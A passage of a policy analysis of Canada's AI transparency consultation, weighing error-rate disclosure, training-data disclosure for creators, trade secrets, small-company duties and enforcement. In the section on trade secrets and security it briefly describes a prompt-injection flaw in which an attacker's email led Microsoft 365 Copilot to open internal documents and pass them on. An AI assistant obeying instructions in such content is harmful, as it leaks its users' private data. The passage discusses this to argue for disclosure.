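Someone who doubts one of these can still support guidance or a voluntary standard. Law professor Michael Geist, the digital rights group OpenMedia and the Canadian Bar Association all favoured more transparency in their replies to ISED, but they want quite different things from it. Industry groups such as CCIA and the Canadian Bankers Association objected to other proposals in earlier consultations, so their objections may not fully apply to whatever ISED proposes next.

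### What people do not know

Geist's main example comes from the aftermath of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), his remarks to a House of Commons committee in March, he said that the minister should not need a meeting with company executives to learn OpenAI's policies on banning users and reporting them to police. He argued that this lack of transparency reduces public trust in AI. That is plausible, but Canadian businesses have still adopted AI quickly. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger if it is based on what people need to know than on a promise of faster adoption.

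None of the three disclosures in Geist's proposed AI Transparency Act describes what a system does well or badly. The first, on safety policies, belongs to the consultation's third area only because ISED also asked there about "governance practices". Geist told a Senate committee (*TRCM Committee appearance, April 21, 2026*) that companies should publish their standards for going beyond flagging content or banning a user. This would help a parent or a police force, but a litigant would still not know how often a chatbot invents court cases.

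Creators' organizations complain more directly about missing information. SOCAN (2025), which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, asked the government during the October 2025 strategy consultation to make AI companies disclose the works they train on. In testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada (2025) that month, a witness told the heritage committee that without transparency, creative industries face an information asymmetry. Only the developer knows whether a song was in the training data, so the songwriter can't tell whether there is anything to license. In a report published by the House of Commons of Canada, the committee recommended requiring developers to disclose their data sources for this reason. The national strategy did not settle the matter. Three weeks after its launch, news and cultural groups were again calling on the government to take a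 position on AI companies' use of copyrighted content (Karadeglija, 2026).

Creators have a stronger claim to this information than many users have to an error rate, because they have no other way to get it. A bakery can try an invoicing assistant on fifty invoices before it subscribes. A songwriter can ask a model for her lyrics, but the model's failure to produce them doesn't prove that the developer left them out of the training data.

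OpenMedia (2026) argues that people can use information only if they have a meaningful choice once they receive it. It fears that a few companies will dominate AI, as a few already dominate telecommunications in Canada, and it wants people to be able to refuse consent, contest an AI system's decision and appeal to a human. The lack of choice matters little to the litigant, who can look up cases on CanLII for free, but a job applicant would gain almost nothing from learning that a résumé-screening tool often makes mistakes unless she could also have a person read her résumé. For people who never chose to use the system, a duty to disclose would be incomplete without a right to act on the information.

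### Whether the market will supply it

ISED acknowledges that developers have good reasons to publish information voluntarily. Doing so can help them establish credibility, gain users' trust, attract investment and stand out from competitors.

Economists have a well-known argument that such incentives can be enough to make companies disclose without a law. Suppose three companies sell invoicing assistants, which get 2%, 6% and 10% of invoices wrong. If no company publishes its rate, buyers assume the average, 6%, so the best company gains by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 8% for the other two, so the company with the 6% rate gains by publishing as well. Buyers can then infer that the last company's rate is 10%, even if it publishes nothing.

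The argument works only if buyers notice when a company publishes no figures and can trust and compare the figures that other companies publish. Often neither condition holds for AI products. The people in the experiment who relied on an assistant that was always wrong drew no conclusions from missing error rates. If the company with the worst assistant can find an easy test on which it gets only 2% wrong, the company can publish that figure and look as good as the best one. The two very different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of test matters.

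The government could address part of this problem by supporting a common, voluntary test. Good companies would then have a reliable way to prove their quality, and buyers would have more reason to be suspicious of companies that didn't. This would fit the Canadian Bar Association's general approach, which combines clearer rules on liability, record-keeping and data protection with international standards, guidance, procurement requirements, research funding and public education.

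A common test would not get developers to disclose their training data, because even an honest developer can lose by publishing it. A complete list of sources might win a few customers, but it would also give rightsholders evidence for a lawsuit. The EU's experience suggests that a legal duty to disclose makes a difference mainly when somebody enforces it. The EU already required developers to publish training summaries when researchers could find only five, and the number rose quickly once the European Commission could issue fines.

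Canada's experience supports the same conclusion, although less clearly. The largest developers never signed the voluntary Code. They publish a lot about capabilities anyway, but very little about data.

### Whether lawmakers can write a useful rule

A law worded as loosely as the Code would be nearly useless. Lawmakers would have to specify what the information must include, which is much easier for some subjects than others.

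Geist's proposals are fairly easy to write into law. A company either has a policy on when to contact the police or it doesn't, and it can count the government demands it receives for user data. An official can also check without much trouble whether a product notice includes the model's version, its training cut-off date and whether the system looks up its answers.

Error rates are harder to require, because somebody has to specify the test as well. Parliament could require deployers to test a product on the job they sell it for, but it should leave the test method to a standard rather than write it into an act. For the bakery's assistant, the test might be to process 200 real invoices, half of them in French, and count the wrong totals. For a general-purpose chatbot, somebody would first have to choose which of its thousands of uses to test.

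Lawmakers would also have to decide when companies must give users any information. The Canadian Bar Association's published summary contains four recommendations, on AI-generated content, interactions with AI, incidents and agents, but none on information about AI systems. Lawmakers could, however, adapt its principle for AI-generated content, which would require disclosure when AI's involvement materially affects people's ability to trust what they see, and not merely because someone used AI. Applied to the third area, this might mean requiring companies to disclose an error rate where people act on a system's answers and can't easily check them. That requirement would cover a bank's assistant but not an app that suggests names for recipes.

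OpenMedia would limit consumer notices to consequential decisions, uses of consumers' data, and points where they can turn to a human or appeal, to avoid disclosure fatigue. Quinn, the dealership's chatbot, would need a notice under this test too, because a car sale is consequential and a salesperson was available.

Both tests are difficult to apply to ChatGPT because it may help with a recipe and then with a court filing. A notice would have to appear when the conversation turned to something consequential. This is technically feasible, since a chatbot that can draft a legal argument can usually detect that it is drafting one, but a regulator would have to check whether the notice appeared when it should.

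### How much detail creators need

Supporters of training-data disclosure disagree about what creators would do with the information. Geist wants developers to disclose which works they used so that creators can opt out by asking for removal. The heritage committee's report also recommends that developers get explicit consent first. SOCAN similarly wants the government to reject any copyright exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works for software to analyze.

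How much detail developers need to disclose depends on whether creators have to opt out or developers have to get consent in advance. If creators have to opt out, each one needs to know whether her own works were used, because developers can keep using them until she objects. A list of the most heavily used websites, like the one in the EU summaries, would not be detailed enough. If developers need consent in advance, they should already have records of it, and disclosure would mainly let outsiders check that the records are complete. A developer can't easily delete one book from a model it has already trained, so a removal request would mainly affect the next model.

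Developers could let creators check whether their work was used without publishing the whole dataset. A novelist could enter a title into a search page and find out whether the developer had used it, while competitors would have trouble reconstructing the dataset. This can be done for books. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors came with a searchable list of nearly 500,000 books, though it covered only those that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. A search would be harder to provide for song lyrics or news articles, which people copy and quote all over the web, often without naming the author.

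The video game association, whose submission the Government of Canada published after the copyright consultation, argued that any disclosure requirement should be narrowly tailored to its purpose. One such requirement could be a search page, which would help creators but not auditors looking for bias. Auditors would need a separate arrangement.

### Whether the benefits are worth the cost

The benefits of disclosure are uncertain. General warnings have had little effect in experiments, and specific descriptions of where a system fails have worked better. Nobody has measured how much other people benefit when journalists and business buyers read the documents for them. The costs depend on how much testing companies have to do and how many people use the result.

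A disclosure rule can be worth its cost for one product but not for another, depending on how many customers the product has. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software company spends $5,000 a year to test its invoicing assistant and publish the error rate, and that a wrong entry costs a bakery $50 to find and fix. With 1,000 customers, the test costs $5 per customer and pays for itself if one customer in ten avoids a single error. With only 20 customers, it costs $250 per customer, and each would have to avoid five errors to cover the cost.

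Requiring each deployer to state what its chatbot may promise would be one of the easiest useful rules to follow, because the statement often takes a single sentence.

Compulsory disclosure may also discourage companies from looking for failures, since they would have to publish every one they find. ISED similarly says that companies have a strong incentive not to report AI incidents, because a report can expose them to lawsuits, regulatory action and reputational damage. As a solution, it gives the example of aviation, where people report safety problems voluntarily and confidentially and are protected from most liability in return. The industry has used the resulting data to address problems before they cause accidents.

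Aviation's solution doesn't fully apply to public information about AI limitations. Passengers don't need to read the reports because they can rely on the airline and its regulator to act on them, whereas chatbot users have to protect themselves, so they need to be told about failures. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by requiring companies to run tests with a minimum number of cases, as well as publish what they know. They could also let companies report newly discovered failures to a regulator in confidence for a limited time.

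### Trade secrets and security

Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and ISED asked how to balance transparency against confidential business information. In an earlier submission, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Canadian Bar Association accepted trade secrecy for some components of AI but preferred transparency, auditing and interoperability standards for many others.

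One way to sort the claims is by what a competitor could find out anyway. A rival can subscribe to the invoicing assistant and measure its error rate in an afternoon, so the rate is hardly a secret. The assistant's permissions are hardly secret either. A developer's method for filtering its training data is different, because no outsider can recover it from the finished product and a rival could save a lot of money by copying it. The exact mix of the training data probably falls between the two.

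Most of the information ordinary users need is what companies have the least reason to hide. Companies' interests conflict more sharply with those of auditors and rightsholders, who want to know about the training data.

There are three common ways to protect information that should stay confidential. Companies can redact published documents, as California allows, but readers can't judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing what was removed, so an official would need access to the original. Companies can also give some readers more detail than others, for example by sending business customers a technical document under a confidentiality agreement. This does little for a small business such as a bakery, which has nobody on staff to read a technical document. Finally, companies can file the full document confidentially with a regulator, but the public then depends on the regulator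 having enough skilled employees to notice problems.

Security is a good reason to delay disclosure, but less often a good reason for permanent secrecy. ISED describes a flaw that researchers found in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant used in many Canadian organizations. An attacker could have sent an email that made Copilot open internal documents and pass them on, without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw, and the public learned about it only in June. Publishing it in January would have helped attackers, but if it had never been published, customers would not have learned that an assistant with access to their email can follow instructions in a stranger's message, a weakness other products may share.

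A law could follow the same order, with a private report, a repair and then a public account by a fixed deadline. Prompt injection complicates this because companies can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, so a deployer can't wait for a complete repair before warning its customers. It should tell them about the general weakness from the start and keep only the details of a particular attack private.

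### Small companies

A rule that is too long or technical would favour companies that can afford lawyers and testing staff. Legislators usually protect small companies by setting a threshold, such as the US$500 million in revenue above which California's heavier duties apply.

This kind of threshold suits the rules it was designed for, because only very large companies can train the most powerful models. It would work badly for information about everyday products, because it would exempt the invoicing company and most car dealerships, whose customers have the fewest other sources of information.

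Varying the duty would make more sense than exempting small companies entirely. A dealership could be required to give its customers one accurate sentence about what its chatbot may do. The invoicing company could be required to do an annual test once it had, say, 500 customers. The developer of a model that millions of people use could be required to do all of this and provide a full technical document. A threshold based on the number of users or the importance of the decisions would also fit the cost calculation better than one based on revenue, since a small company can have many users.

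Small companies also buy AI systems. The bakery would pay slightly more for its assistant if the supplier passed on the cost of testing, but it would get information that a bank can demand in a contract. Exempting the supplier would spare one small business the cost of testing but leave a thousand others without that information.

### Rules and figures that go out of date

In April, Geist warned senators against locking in rules that may not fit. His proposals avoid much of this problem, because a company can update a policy or count this year's police demands regardless of what its models can do. A prescribed test would become outdated much faster, as Artificial Analysis found with its own tests.

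The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 Canadian organizations, proposed a partial solution in *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament would write risk tiers into the law, and the government could add new categories by regulation. Adding a category this way is faster than amending an act, but the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which left "high-impact" systems undefined, showed the danger of leaving too much to be decided later. It would be better for Parliament to decide who must disclose information, to whom and on what subjects, and for regulations or standards to specify the current tests.

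The published figures also go out of date, because developers often replace their models. If the invoicing company had to repeat a $5,000 test after every update to the underlying model, it might spend more on testing than on improvements, or put off an update that would help its customers.

Lawmakers could instead require a new test after a major change and a date on all other test results. A notice might read, "Wrong total on 3 of 200 invoices, tested in March 2027. The underlying model has changed since then." Adding the second sentence would take almost no work, and the bakery would know to check a few invoices itself. A test based on the customer's actual task also stays useful longer than a general benchmark. Two hundred invoices will still be a fair test of an invoicing assistant in five years, even if every assistant gets them all right.

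### Differences from foreign rules

Companies that sell in several countries don't want to write a different document for each one, and the Canadian Bar Association recommended interoperable international standards. Canada could accept a foreign document as compliance with its own law. A developer that had published a transparency report for California, or a training summary in the EU's format, would then only have to link to it and perhaps provide a French translation. This is called mutual recognition when countries accept each other's documents, but Canada could accept foreign documents before other countries agreed to accept its own.

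This would address much of CCIA's worry that Canadian rules could disadvantage foreign suppliers. It would also lower the risk that developers delay or skip releasing a product in Canada because the market is too small to justify extra paperwork.

The drawbacks are that Canada would also adopt the gaps in the foreign rules and would depend on documents that developers could stop producing if another country changed its law. Canada could protect itself by specifying the information it wants and accepting any foreign document that contains it. Most large developers would then need to write only one new document, a short Canadian statement in English and French about the product's main tasks.

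### Who would enforce it

OpenMedia cautions the government against relying on disclosure alone to fill every gap. It argues that regulation will work only with a strong, independent regulator. It objects to the government's plan, in Bill C-36, to create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission within a ministry whose main interest, according to OpenMedia, is promoting investment in AI. Critics of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act made nearly the same complaint about the minister who would have enforced it.

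An official deciding whether a major investor's reported error rates were misleading would have a conflict of interest, because the official would work for a ministry that wanted the investment. The EU's experience with training summaries also suggests that OpenMedia is right to care about enforcement as much as about the wording of the duty.

OpenMedia defends the independent Privacy Commissioner's role in enforcing privacy rights where AI is involved. The Commissioner would be a natural choice to handle complaints about personal information in training data, but would be less suited to deciding whether a chatbot's published hallucination rate is accurate. That is closer to what the Competition Bureau does when it investigates advertising. Dividing the work between existing bodies would be quicker than creating a new one, but users might not know where to complain. The Canadian Bar Association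 wants the government to coordinate incident reports with existing reporting duties so that overlapping or trivial reports don't obscure serious ones.

Any new regime would also take time. Geist doubts that C-36 will improve transparency in automated decisions before 2030. If a separate AI Transparency Act took as long, the first compulsory notices would describe products that don't exist yet. This is another reason to keep specific tests out of the act.

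### Since the consultation closed

Respondents began publishing their views as soon as the consultation ended. Geist posted his submission on September 23, OpenMedia a summary on October 5, and the Canadian Bar Association followed on October 22.

ISED did not appear to have published its "What We Heard" report by early December 2026, which is not yet unusual. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) reports that the government held its earlier consultation on the AI strategy in October 2025 and published a summary about three months later, on February 2, 2026. At the same pace, the new report would appear around the end of December. The earlier summary listed transparent governance and risk-based regulation among its main themes, but the strategy that followed in June still left open what to do about capabilities and limitations. Strong support for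 disclosure in the new report would therefore not guarantee a bill.

When the consultation opened, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said it would help shape "practical and effective transparency measures" (quoted in Lexpert, *Federal government seeks public feedback on improving artificial intelligence transparency*). This suggests he expected to adopt some measures, though they could be voluntary. ISED describes the strategy as a five-year plan for legislation, investments and programs, so the government has plenty of time. Parliament may add to the pressure before then. The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, which heard from Geist in the spring, has until December 31, 2026, to submit its final report on the effects of AI in Canada, including ethics, privacy and safety.

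ISED has said it might use AI tools to process the replies. This could save officials weeks of reading, and tired officials make mistakes too. But a model that sorts thousands of comments into themes could put an unusual argument under the wrong theme, or summarize a position that nobody took. For example, it could count a respondent who wrote that disclosure should be compulsory for banks but not for bakeries simply as a supporter of compulsory disclosure. Small groups have the most to lose, because a misread submission may be the only one that made their point.

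ISED could guard against this by publishing the model's name, its task, and how often employees disagreed with its output when they checked a sample. If ISED posts the submissions online, respondents could also compare the summary with what they wrote.
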